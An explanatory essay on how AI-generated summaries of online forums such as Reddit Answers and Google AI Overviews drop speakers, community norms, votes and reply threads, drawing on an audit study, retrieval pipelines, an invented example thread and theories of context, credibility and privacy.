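# What AI summaries of online communities lose when they drop speakers, norms, votes and threads

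## What surrounds a comment, and what does an AI summary do with it?

An AI summary of an online community is a text that a language model generates from posts, comments and reviews that many people wrote for one another. Search engines and forum platforms now offer such summaries above the discussions or in place of them, so people who would once have read a conversation among a dozen others now read a single text in one voice. Google puts an AI Overview, a short AI-written answer with links, at the top of many results pages. OpenAI's ChatGPT can search the web before it replies. Reddit, a large discussion site, has Reddit Answers, which draws only on Reddit threads.

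Each comment on a forum comes with social context: who wrote it, what the community expects of its members, how other people voted, and which comment it answers. Readers use this context, often without noticing, to work out what the comment means and how much to believe it. An AI summary usually leaves out much of this context.

### Speaker, norms, votes and replies

Sites display social context differently. Reddit has thousands of communities, called subreddits, on many subjects. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and Hacker News is a single forum for people interested in technology and start-ups.

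Reddit shows a speaker's username, sometimes with flair, a label such as "physician" that moderators in some communities check. Stack Exchange adds a reputation total and badges to the name, while Hacker News shows only the username and keeps other user details on a profile page.

Norms are the hardest kind of context to see. Reddit told California's attorney general in a 2023 filing that, in addition to sitewide rules, each community has its own, which volunteer moderators create and enforce. Most Stack Exchange sites close questions that invite opinion or chat. Hacker News has a single page of guidelines for everyone that encourage curiosity and discourage snark.

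Reddit shows a score beside each comment, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stack Exchange also scores every answer, and the person who asked the question can mark one as accepted. Hacker News shows a comment's score only to its author, but other readers can get some idea of it from the order of comments and the faded text of unpopular ones.

Replies form a tree. Reddit and Hacker News indent each reply under the comment it answers, many levels deep. On Stack Exchange every answer responds to the question, and short remarks sit in a flat list below each answer.

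### An invented thread

The thread below is invented. In a home-repair subreddit where regulars like to respond to risky plans with dry jokes, someone asks whether it is all right to run a space heater from an extension cord.

| Comment | Flair | Replies to | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Electrician | the question | No. Plug it straight into the wall. | 412 |
| B | none | the question | Done it for years. | 35 |
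| C | none | B | That is how my garage burned. | 290 |
| D | none | the question | Sure, and keep the fire brigade on speed dial. | 510 |
| E | none | the question | Works fine. | 3 |
| F | none | the question | Works fine here. | 2 |

Nobody who reads this on the page would think the community approves. A knows the trade. The word "that" in C refers to B's habit, so C is rebutting B as well as telling a story. D is joking, which many people could guess from the words, but the forum's humour and the 510 points make it plain. Hardly anyone agreed with E and F.

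### The steps from thread to summary

The companies behind these tools do not publish their full designs. Outsiders know the general pattern from company documentation and from academic work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds relevant passages and a language model then writes from them. Outsiders also have a large audit of Reddit Answers, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), which put 10,000 questions to the tool three times each and compared the 30,000 answers with the threads behind them, which held 14.68 million comments.

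AI Overviews and ChatGPT search are web-wide tools, so forums are one source among many for them, and sometimes a very small one. Two OpenAI models that Goyal and colleagues tested with web search almost never cited Reddit. Reddit Answers is a platform tool run by Reddit, which already holds every vote, label and reply link, so anything missing from the answers is missing because of how Reddit built the tool.

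A web-wide tool first collects comments by crawling public pages, and a forum can help the crawler by adding structured data, or machine-readable labels. Google's *Discussion forum (DiscussionForumPosting) structured data* lists the labels that Google accepts. A forum must supply each post's author name, date and content. It may also supply a link to the author's profile, a count of likes, the name of the subforum and the replies, nested as they are on the site. The list has no property for a community's rules and none made for flair, so norms can be lost at this stage. A forum that supplies only the required labels loses the votes too. No documentation shows whether any of these labels reach the model that writes AI Overviews. When Google added a label for machine-generated posts, Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said how its ranking or display systems would use it.

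AI companies can also get Reddit's content through a licence. Google announced in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it had gained access to Reddit's Data API, a live structured feed, in early 2024. Fortune (2024) valued the deal at $60 million. OpenAI (2024) signed up for the same feed that May on undisclosed terms. Reddit announced no new AI licensing deals with its summer 2026 results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

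Google's announcement also mentions "enhanced signals" that help it understand Reddit content, but doesn't specify them. Goyal and colleagues obtained scores and whole reply trees through Reddit's official API, so paying customers probably get at least that much. If so, the collected data includes votes and reply structure, which are lost at a later stage.

Next the system cuts the text into passages, because short passages are easier to search and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, which is to split the text by a fixed rule, rank the pieces and keep the best. The rule can be as crude as a set length. In a comparison included in *PIXELRAG* (2026), a paper on retrieval from web pages, cuts that followed the page's structure gave more coherent pieces than fixed-length cuts. In the heater thread,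 a fixed-length cut could fall between B and C. The second passage would then open with "That is how my garage burned", with nothing to show what "that" was. It would also lack the name of the subreddit, which appears only once, at the top of the page. No company has published how it cuts up forum threads, so this is a risk of the general method, not a known fault of a particular product.

Retrieval, the selection of passages for the model to read, is better documented. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several related ones and searches for them all at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. In a 2024 blog post on AI Overviews, Google said that the model works with its ordinary ranking systems and should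 show only information that top web results support. A passage can therefore be selected because it matches one narrow search, regardless of the rest of its thread.

A system can also use social context at this stage without showing it to the reader. Google excludes adult-only subreddits from AI Overviews but still indexes them in ordinary search, so the community a comment was posted in determines whether it can appear in an overview. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) uses this rule to study how AI search affects Reddit. Votes also seem to affect which comments Reddit Answers selects. Goyal and colleagues ranked the comments in each thread by score and found that those the tool selected had a median rank at the 91st percentile, compared with the 45th for those it did not select. They could observe only the tool's inputs and outputs, so it may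 use the scores directly, or it may select comments for qualities that voters also like.

Top-level comments, which answer the original post directly, made up about 92% of the selected comments but only 53% of all comments. Deeper replies had much lower odds of selection, even after the researchers allowed for score, length and age. A correction posted under a bad answer is a reply, like C in the heater thread. A typical AI answer also drew on about seven communities, each with its own rules and habits. The choice of sources largely determines the answer. For questions from large communities, two runs of the same question that retrieved identical sources gave nearly identical answers in 89.6% of cases.

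Most RAG systems then convert the web page to plain text by stripping out its HTML, the code that marks headings, tables and nested blocks, before passing the text to the model. They do this to shorten the input. Tan and colleagues found that an average page ran to more than 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that over 90% of those were styling, scripts and other clutter. But stripping the HTML also removes structure. On a typical forum page, the nesting of HTML blocks shows that C answers B. Without it, B and C are two remarks in a row, and a score may disappear or become a stray number with no link to its comment. This is again an inference from what the method does to headings and tables.

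Tan and colleagues report better answers on six question-answering datasets when their system kept the HTML. In the *PIXELRAG* experiments, raw HTML did worse than plain text on nearly every benchmark because the tags overwhelmed the model, even though the search step worked about as well. Tan and colleagues, however, cleaned each page down to about 6% of its original length and then pruned it further before the model read it, so structure seems to help if the page is cleaned first. Both teams used general question-answering benchmarks, so neither result shows how well a model would follow an argument between commenters.

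A licensed feed or a platform's own database avoids the problem because scores, authors and reply links arrive as separate fields. Engineers must then choose which fields to give the model. Neither Google nor OpenAI said which ones it would use when announcing its Reddit deal.

More signs of who is speaking disappear when the model writes its answer. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of tokens in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but 0.06% in its answers. Goyal and colleagues put a sample of the same questions to two general-purpose OpenAI models and also found little first-person wording (0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5), so the pattern is not unique to Reddit's tool. Past-tense wording fell as well, from 2.7% to 0.9%. "Done it for years" describes one person's history, but a summary can easily turn it into "this can work", which is advice. Hedging words, however, were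 slightly more common in Reddit's answers than in the comments.

Last, the system adds links, which restore some context. Reddit Answers includes quotations in its text, each with a small tag that names the subreddit and links to the original comment. A panel lists the source threads with their scores and comment counts. The scores are for whole threads, though, and a popular thread can contain a very unpopular comment. The journalist Becca Caddy, who tested the tool for TechRadar's *I tried Reddit Answers*, liked how easily the links led back to the discussion but missed watching people disagree and qualify their experience. Google's AI Overviews have links too, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) described five changes to them that the company announced in May 2026. Readers still have to click a link to see a comment's speaker,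 votes and replies.

### The same thread without its context

Suppose that a system passes on the words of all six heater comments and nothing else, and that the model counts opinions. B, E and F are for it. D begins with "Sure". That makes four out of six, and the summary, also invented, might read:

> Users mostly favour running a space heater from an extension cord. Several say it works fine, and one has done it for years. Another recommends plugging the heater straight into the wall, and one mentions a garage fire.

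None of the comments in the summary is made up, but it presents all six as equal opinions, even though nearly all the votes went to the ones that warn against the idea. It also refers to the electrician as "another" user, leaves out the cause of the fire, and counts the joke as a yes.

In May 2024, soon after Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, the feature suggested that searchers who asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the suggestion to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Google conceded that some AI Overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", and said it had since limited satire, humour and user-written material that could mislead. The fixes it listed keep certain comments out,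 but none of them gives the model more of the surrounding thread.

That was an early version of the product, and a current model might well catch both jokes from the wording alone. The heater summary is also close to a worst case. If Reddit Answers handled this thread as it handled most of those in the audit, it would probably choose D and A, the two highest-scoring top-level comments, and leave out C, E and F. C is the only first-hand account of a fire. If the model recognized D as a joke, the summary would give a clear no. If it took D as a serious opinion, the summary would show the community as evenly split.

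## What do theories of context say happens when words are moved?

Scholars were studying what happens when words reach the wrong audience long before AI could summarize a thread. Their best-known idea is context collapse, in which separate audiences merge into one, so words meant for one group reach all of them. The idea grew out of work on television and mostly concerns the problem this creates for the speaker, so it doesn't fit AI summaries well. Ideas from linguistic anthropology, sociology and the ethics of privacy fit better.

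### One speaker, many audiences

In the 1985 book *No Sense of Place*, Joshua Meyrowitz argued that electronic media such as television had merged social situations that used to be separate. Marwick and boyd (2010) retell one of his examples in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*. Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, normally used one style with black audiences and another with white ones. On television he had to choose one, and he chose the style he used with black audiences, which engaged black viewers and alienated white ones.

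danah boyd carried the idea to the internet. A 2002 thesis by boyd discussed "collapsed contexts", and boyd soon applied the phrase to Friendster, an early social network where gay men, geeks and devotees of the Burning Man festival discovered that they were all on the same site. Wesch (2009), in *YouTube and You*, turned to people who record very personal video diaries addressed to nobody in particular. Wesch did not treat the result as simply a loss: the webcam made room for deep self-reflection, and for connections that felt profound even though they were loose and fleeting.

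Marwick and boyd then asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets. They asked their own followers, people whose tweets appeared in the public timeline, the most-followed accounts and a group with 1,000 to 15,000 followers. They got 226 replies from 181 users. The replies were short messages rather than conventional interviews. The sample was not representative, so the study shows what strategies exist but can't show how common they are.

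Some of Marwick and boyd's respondents pictured friends when they tweeted, some pictured fans, and some said they tweeted only to themselves. Several imagined an ideal reader much like themselves. To cope with the mixture of real readers, people censored themselves or balanced professional posts with harmless personal ones. One person would not tweet anything unfit for a mother, employer or professor to see. Marwick and boyd call such a reader the "nightmare reader", and argue that writing for this reader limits people to topics that are safe for everyone. They also noticed that users who reposted a tweet often altered it, and that the original author's name could disappear. They mention this to explain why writers can't know their audience, and don't discuss how it affects readers.

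Davis and Jurgenson (2014) divide context collapse into two kinds. In a context collusion, someone merges audiences on purpose, like a couple who invite colleagues, relatives and old friends to their wedding. In a context collision, the merging is unintentional, as when an employer comes across a post meant for friends. An AI summary is hard to classify because the company that builds the tool merges the comments deliberately, while the commenter may never find out. Tressie McMillan Cottom's essay *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight* discusses a similar case, in which journalists build stories out of public tweets. McMillan Cottom accepts that a tweet from an open account will travel beyond the writer's followers. The word "forced" in the title emphasizes a third party's decision to move the tweet, and AI companies make the same kind of decision.

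Most research on context collapse is about the mixing of audiences, but different periods of time can also be mixed. Sites store old posts beside new ones, so a remark from one period of someone's life can resurface in another and look current.

Szabla and Blommaert object that the theory rests on an imagined past in which communication was simple and people knew who was listening. The objection applies to forums too. Even before AI summaries, strangers were arriving at Reddit threads from search engines, and many of them didn't know the local jokes. A fair test therefore compares an AI summary with the page a stranger would otherwise have read, not with an ideal conversation among insiders.

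### Many speakers, one reader

In nearly all of this work, one person speaks to several audiences. An AI summary reverses the arrangement by combining what many people said into one answer, in a single voice, for one reader, though parts of the theory still hold.

An AI tool can also put a comment in front of readers its writer did not have in mind. In the invented heater thread, the commenter who wrote "Sure, and keep the fire brigade on speed dial" was writing for regulars who like dry jokes. Someone who asks an AI tool about extension cords is outside that audience, just as Carmichael's white viewers were outside the audience at a Black Power rally.

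Time collapse may be worse in a summary. A forum normally dates each comment, but a summary in the present tense can put an old comment beside one from last week, as happened with the 11-year-old comment behind Google's pizza glue answer. This matters a good deal for questions about software or visa rules, where a correct answer can go out of date, but hardly at all for questions about heaters. Goyal and colleagues measured a fall in past-tense wording in Reddit Answers, which fits this worry, although a tool that only turned stories into advice would produce the same fall.

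The theory's account of speakers fits AI summaries poorly. Carmichael and the Twitter users knew they faced a mixed audience and adjusted to it, but someone who posted on a forum in 2015 could not have adjusted to a tool that didn't exist. Marwick and boyd also trace much of the strain to sites that require a single, verifiable identity, whereas Reddit users write under pseudonyms, and summaries often drop even those. The commenter who wrote "Done it for years" is unlikely to be embarrassed, but a reader who follows the advice might lose a garage. Self-censorship could return if people come to expect AI tools to use whatever they post, but it would affect future comments, not the ones that tools summarize today.

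Summaries also weaken feedback. Marwick and boyd stress that a networked audience can answer the speaker, who then adjusts. Someone who reads only the summary can't ask which heater the commenter owns, and the commenter doesn't learn that anyone took the advice.

Most importantly, the theory of context collapse explains little about the merging of speakers. It doesn't cover what happens when a tool combines an electrician's warning with a stranger's boast, or drops the link between a claim and its rebuttal.

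### Lifting talk out of its setting

Bauman and Briggs (1990), in *Poetics and performance as critical perspectives on language and social life*, start from the words instead of the audience. They study storytelling, ritual speech and other verbal art, and ask how people make a stretch of talk into a unit that someone can lift out of its setting. This process, called entextualization, comes in degrees, and a text can carry traces of its history with it.

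Bauman and Briggs also argue that taking words out of one setting always means putting them into another. They list six things that can change when words move. The table applies their list to the heater thread and its invented summary.

| What can change | What it covers | In the heater summary |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whether the new speaker presents the words as a quotation, a repetition or something else | "Works fine" becomes "Several say it works fine" |
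| Form | Grammar, style and genre | Six remarks become one paragraph |
| Function | What the words are for | A joke that warns people off becomes a vote in favour |
| Indexical grounding | What words such as "I", "here" and "that" point to | "That is how my garage burned" becomes "a garage fire", with no cause |
| Translation | Movement between languages or media | No change here, but common when the question and the thread are in different languages |
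| The new setting | The structure that forms around the moved words | A conversation becomes an answer to one person's question |

The change of function is the most damaging here. Silverstein (2019) makes the related point in *Texts, Entextualized and Artifactualized* that a text captures both what someone said and what saying it counted as doing. In the fire-brigade joke, for example, "sure" counted as a no.

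A storyteller can merge several tellings into a summary and still keep track of the speakers. Bauman and Briggs describe Melaquías Romero, a storyteller in New Mexico, who summarized a well-known treasure tale, performed his parents' version, and then retold it from other versions. One scene was a dialogue between a sheepherder and his boss. The boss had repeated it to another sheepherder, who told two friends, who told Romero. Romero's telling included how each friend had presented the dialogue to him.

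Human experts also misread statements when they miss the context. Bauman and Briggs cite the scholar Américo Paredes, who found that ethnographers had filled the literature on Mexican-American society with errors because they took people's answers as sincere statements of fact, when some of their informants were joking or playing to stereotypes.

Bauman and Briggs think that recording "the context" in full can't solve the problem, because the list of relevant circumstances is never complete and whoever compiles it decides what counts. They recommend looking for the signals that participants give about what matters. The word "that" in "That is how my garage burned" is such a signal. They also call moving a text "an act of control", since only some people have the access and authority to do it. Reddit's licensing deals are an example of unequal access.

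Their account implies that comments that depend on their surroundings should lose more meaning in a summary than comments that stand alone. Researchers could test this by counting the words in each comment that refer to something outside it, then asking people who have read the whole thread whether the summary represents the comment accurately. Errors should rise with the number of such words, even among comments of similar length and score. Goyal and colleagues' finding that Reddit Answers seldom selects deep replies is consistent with this, but it only shows which comments the tool selects, not whether the tool distorts them.

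Researchers would need to analyse jokes separately in this test, because a tool could copy a joke intact and still lose the forum's sense of humour. Bauman and Briggs argue that performance, meaning artful talk that invites an audience to judge it, is especially easy to detach from its context. The fire-brigade joke, for example, does not refer to another comment and reads well alone.

### Who stands behind the words

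In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and who is committed to them. In everyday talk we usually assume that one person fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. Goffman used the broader term "footing" for shifts in people's stance towards what they say. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, finds that term almost bewilderingly wide but treats the division of the speaker as its core.

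The division is useful whenever people quote each other. Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which Ann tells a story and repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann is the animator and Don is the author. Ann's story presents Don as responsible for the remark, and her telling also shows what she thinks of him for making it.

If an AI tool turns "Done it for years" into "This can work", the tool is the animator, because Goffman's definition concerns only the production of the words. The language model is the nearest thing to an author, since the commenter never wrote that sentence. A principal is much harder to find. The commenter vouched only for their own experience, and the company may not endorse every sentence its tool generates. "Users mostly favour" has the same problem, because nobody in the thread spoke for users in general. Goffman noticed something similar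 in proverbs, which let a speaker call on "an anonymous authority wider and different from ourselves".

A principal also speaks in some capacity, which can give the words their authority. When the summary attributes the electrician's "No" to "another" user, it keeps the advice but omits the reason to trust it.

In the Reddit Answers audit, first-person wording nearly vanished but hedges became slightly more common. Goffman's account of hedging helps interpret this odd result. He argues that people who write "I think" put some distance between themselves and the claim but still stand behind the hedged statement as a whole, as a report of their own doubt. "This may work" in a summary may not report anyone's doubt, so a count of hedges can't show whether the tool kept the commenters' uncertainty or added hedges elsewhere.

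If Goffman's roles matter to readers, removing the speaker should change whom they hold responsible. Researchers could show one group the sentence "A heater works fine on an extension cord", show another group the same sentence with "according to one commenter" added, and ask both who would be at fault if it were wrong. The first group should name the tool or the community more often and agree less among themselves. If the two groups answered alike, the principal would still be missing from the text, but its absence would make little difference to readers.

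### The terms on which people shared

People also share information on certain terms, and moving the information can break those terms. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that gathering and spreading information must fit the norms of the context it came from. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who can appropriately tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Other norms govern where the information may go next.

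In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a later version of the theory, Nissenbaum (2019) describes each flow of personal information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the condition on which it moves. Leaving one out makes the description ambiguous. Nissenbaum uses this scheme to argue against the claim that public information is free for any use. Court records are public both on paper in a courthouse and online, but comparing the five things can show that the flow has changed.

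When someone describes a symptom in an online group for people with a chronic illness, the recipients are mostly fellow patients. The condition for sharing may be reciprocity, since members tell their stories to people who tell theirs. If an AI company licenses the forum's data and its tool uses the post, the recipient becomes anyone who asks a related question, and a sale replaces reciprocity, even if the wording of the post stays the same.

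Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of established norms but accepts that some new flows of information may be justified. Judging a new flow means weighing the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. An AI answer that passed on useful advice from patients might serve the purposes of health care, but one that frightened patients out of posting would damage those purposes. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call this trust in established norms naive, because powerful people often set them. On a forum, those people might be the platform's owners or its longest-standing members.

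Dropping the speaker's name can be a gain under Nissenbaum's theory, which concerns information about particular people. But merging posts can also reveal things that no single speaker disclosed. Nissenbaum repeats a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about a party at which a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says that he was the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks knows who the murderer is. An AI tool that combines posts from many threads could similarly expose people through details that were harmless where they were posted.

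Contextual integrity has little to do with accuracy. A summary could get the heater thread badly wrong without violating it, because "works fine" reveals almost nothing about anyone.

The main claim Nissenbaum's theory makes about public posts is easy to test, because she and Kirsten Martin have already run two large studies using vignettes, short descriptions in which researchers vary one detail at a time. Participants' privacy judgements depended on all five parts of a flow. A forum version would keep the symptom post the same and vary who receives it and on what condition: a member reads it, a search engine links to it, an AI tool paraphrases it for a stranger, or a company pays for it. The theory implies that forum users will rate these cases differently even though the post is public in all of them. If they don't, the "public is public" argument is closer to how they think.

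## Why does it matter who is speaking?

People believe the same words more readily when they trust the person who said them. Psychologists showed this in experiments around 1950, and found that the effect can wear off as readers stop connecting what they read with its source. When an AI summary leaves out the speakers, readers never make that connection.

### The same article from two sources

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment with Yale history students. Each student read a booklet of four articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its source. Some students read the submarine article under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same text under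 the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% considered trustworthy.

The students answered opinion questions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 who attended all three sessions. Each read four articles, for a total of 244 readings, half of them from trusted sources. In the table, "net change" is the share of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which a student moved away.

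| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact quiz right after reading | 84.0% correct | 81.5% correct |
| Net change of opinion right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Net change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The students learned about as much from either kind of source, but at first they believed the trusted sources far more. The gap was widest for the submarine article, which produced a net opinion change of 36% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and none when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Four weeks later, the overall gap had disappeared.

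Psychologists call a delayed rise in the influence of a doubtful message the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the effect only requires people to stop thinking of the source when the topic comes up. A student might remember reading *Pravda* and still not think of it when someone asks about submarines. An earlier explanation was that people remember the message and forget who sent it, but more than half of the students could still name the sources after four weeks.

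Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, which *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called notoriously difficult to obtain. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) then pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. When a message came with a reason for doubt, its influence rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. The opinions of people who had read no message rose by the same amount, so on average there was no real sleeper effect. The influence of messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The most dependable finding is therefore that the gap between trusted and doubted messages narrows, mostly because trusted messages lose some of their influence.

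A real rise, of about 0.25, did appear when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they read. The rise also varied with the kind of doubt, from 0.02 for distrusted sources to 0.22 for notes declaring a message false, though the notes always came after the message, which may explain part of the difference. The 7.4-point rise at Yale was therefore an unusually strong result for a distrusted source.

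For AI summaries, the most useful comparison is with messages that have no stated source. The Yale experiment had no such group, so it couldn't show whether Oppenheimer's name made readers believe an article more or *Pravda*'s made them believe it less. Kumkale and Albarracín found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no stated source. They presume that readers took the source to be credible when nobody told them otherwise. If that holds for forum comments, a summary that drops a doubtful speaker will make the claim more convincing. The Yale students took weeks to stop connecting an article with *Pravda*, but readers of such a summary never learn that the source was doubtful.

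The pooled experiments are an imperfect comparison for AI summaries because they used persuasive messages averaging about 500 words, while a summary may give a comment half a sentence. Readers also have opinions about Google or Reddit, and may treat the site itself as a source.

A link lets readers find out afterwards who was speaking, but learning about a source late may work less well than learning about it early. Pratkanis and colleagues found that the sleeper effect mostly appears when the reason for doubt comes last, which fits this. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers an explanation. People who know early on that a source is unreliable take this into account as they work out what happened. People who find out later store the fact separately, so it should affect their judgement for a while and then fade. If so, a few words about the speaker before the claim should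 help readers more than a link after it.

### Credentials on a screen

Readers online often have little more than a name and a label by which to judge a speaker. Morris, Counts and colleagues (2012), in *Tweeting is Believing?*, asked Twitter users what information they considered when deciding whether to believe a tweet, and found that search engines showed little of it. They then ran experiments that varied features of the tweets. Participants were poor at telling true tweets from false ones by content alone, and the username influenced their judgments.

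Warranting theory, which Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed in 2002, is about how people decide whether someone's online claims match the offline person. A warrant is a cue that connects the two. *Warranting via Ventriloquism* explains that a warrant is worth more when the person it describes seems unable to manipulate it. For example, what friends write about a Facebook user's looks can influence readers more than what the user writes. The theory implies that forum readers should give more weight to flair that moderators have checked than to a comment that begins "I'm a nurse".

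Readers don't always seem to be this careful. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people medical posts in the style of X. Adding "Dr." or "MD" to the display name made the posts more credible, and the two titles worked equally well. The effect was modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how much participants' beliefs changed. Neither a relevant medical background in the profile nor a link to a scientific source had a detectable effect.

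This result fits poorly with warranting theory's idea that people reward cues that are hard to fake, since anyone can type "Dr." into a display name, whereas a reader can open a link and check it. It is not a clean test of the theory, because none of the cues about the person were verified and the link supported the claim, not the person. The title may simply have been easier to notice. Li and colleagues also simulated a social network in which malicious accounts argued against the experts. Stopping those accounts from posing as experts helped more than reducing their number.

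Forums differ in how they check expertise. On Reddit's r/science, members must send moderators proof, such as a diploma, to get flair showing a degree. The rules of r/psychotherapy ban people who pose as therapists but mention proof only for users who appeal a ban, according to the copy in *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021). If a summary attributes advice to "a therapist on Reddit", readers can't tell whether anyone checked that claim.

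It is also hard to check a user's stated expertise afterwards. *Verifying the Medical Specialty from User Profile of Online Community* (2018) tested a method that compares the specialty on a user's profile with the user's posts. On a forum for Ukrainian doctors, the method verified the specialty on about 26% of profiles and found incorrect information on about 5%. Many of the other users may well have been honest, since the method counted anyone who had posted too little as unverified. Even a match shows only that someone writes like a cardiologist, for example, which is weaker evidence than a medical licence.

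### Competence, stake and experience

Readers who know who wrote a comment may be able to tell whether the writer understands the subject, has something to gain, or has firsthand experience. Most people can't assess wiring advice directly, but the "Electrician" flair in the invented heater thread helps them judge whether the person giving it is likely to be competent.

A speaker's stake in the subject can be a reason to discount what they say, even if they are competent. If the commenter who wrote "Works fine" sold extension cords, readers would want to know. Hovland and Weiss describe an earlier study of an American army film in which soldiers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was meant to inform. But they point out that suspicious people may resist any message, which weakens this evidence. Their own experiment can't isolate the effect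 of a stake either, because Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in both expertise and motive.

First-hand experience matters separately from expertise. The commenter whose garage burned is worth hearing even if they know nothing about wiring. Park, Kwak and colleagues, whose study of r/science is discussed below, cite interviews in which users of the question-and-answer site Quora found answers more authoritative when the expert who wrote them had first-hand information.

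Expertise, financial interest and personal experience don't always go together. A surgeon may know how often an operation leaves patients with numbness and earn money from performing it, but never have had the operation. A patient may know exactly what the numbness is like after nine months and have no idea how common it is. Readers can use both comments if they know which one came from the surgeon and which from the patient.

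### From "I had this surgery" to "this surgery causes"

Suppose a patient writes about numbness after a knee operation. The invented sentences below show how a summary could gradually turn that comment into a general claim.

| Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|
| "I had this surgery and my knee was still numb a year later." | One person had the operation and was numb a year later |
| "One user reports numbness a year after this surgery." | The same, at second hand |
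| "Patients report long-term numbness after this surgery." | It has happened to several people |
| "This surgery causes long-term numbness." | The operation is the cause, and the effect is general |

The patient knows best whether their own knee is numb, but is a poor authority on why it is numb or how common this is. The last sentence therefore claims more than the patient could vouch for. It also leaves out details that would help readers judge how far the story applies to them. Readers who see "I" can consider that people with bad results may be more likely to post, or ask how old the patient was.

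The change can also create an apparent disagreement. If a surgeon in the same thread writes that lasting numbness is rare, both comments can be true. But "this surgery causes long-term numbness" seems to contradict "lasting numbness is rare", so a tool might report that users disagree or keep only one of the claims.

Word counts alone can't show how often summaries turn one person's experience into a general claim. Goyal and colleagues found that first-person wording almost vanished from Reddit Answers, but a phrase like "one user reports" contains no first-person words and still makes clear that the claim comes from one person. To measure the problem, researchers would have to compare individual sentences with the comments behind them and count how many overgeneralize.

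### When a name or title misleads

A speaker's identity can also mislead readers. In *Trust me, I have a Ph.D*, Park, Kwak and colleagues (2020) studied posts on r/science from 2014 to 2017. They compared posts by people with doctoral flair to posts by people without flair, matched on the topic and style of the title and the poster's reputation on Reddit. The posts with doctoral flair scored about 188 points higher on average. On r/EverythingScience, a smaller and more casual community, the difference was about 14 points.

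Park and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which one good quality colours people's judgement of everything else. This is plausible because posts on r/science had to link to recent peer-reviewed research, and a poster's doctorate doesn't change the paper they link to. Still, people with doctorates may choose more interesting papers, and the matching, which relied on titles, would miss much of that difference. The average may also depend on a few very popular posts, since half of all posts on r/science scored 1 or less.

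The same pattern may extend to comments. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that only 1% to 5% of users in the Reddit communities it covered had flair, but that these users had a high chance of writing the top-scoring comment in a thread, especially if their flair marked them as experts. Experts may write better comments, so this doesn't show that their authority was unearned.

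Names can also lead readers to believe a speaker less than they should. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice when prejudice is the cause. A username that suggests a woman, a foreigner or a teenager could have this effect on a forum. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female senders of medical posts, but their study of 180 people could easily have missed a small one, and it did not test other kinds of prejudice.

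Leaving out identity can therefore help. An unverified "MD" label can't mislead readers who never see it, and they judge a good answer from an unpopular kind of speaker more fairly. This benefit is probably greatest when readers can test an answer themselves, for example by running a few lines of code, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote them.

The case for removing speakers is weaker for medical and legal advice, which is harder to test. It depends on readers judging an argument on its merits when they can't see who made it, but Morris and colleagues' participants were bad at judging truth from content alone, and people in the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled seem to have assumed that an unnamed source was credible. Readers may still believe a claim after a false "MD" is removed from it.

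### How to tell the two effects apart

Most of these experiments measure how much people believe a message. To find out whether knowing who is speaking helps readers, researchers need to measure whether people believe the right messages. They could collect forum answers known to be right or wrong, show them to readers with and without the speakers' details, and ask how likely each answer is to be true.

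Suppose readers who see no names give correct answers an average rating of 60% and wrong answers 50%, a gap of 10 points. If showing names raises the rating for correct answers to 75% and lowers it for wrong ones to 45%, the gap grows to 30 points, and the names are helping readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. If both ratings rise by 10 points, the gap stays at 10 points, and the names are making readers trust correct and wrong answers more by the same amount.

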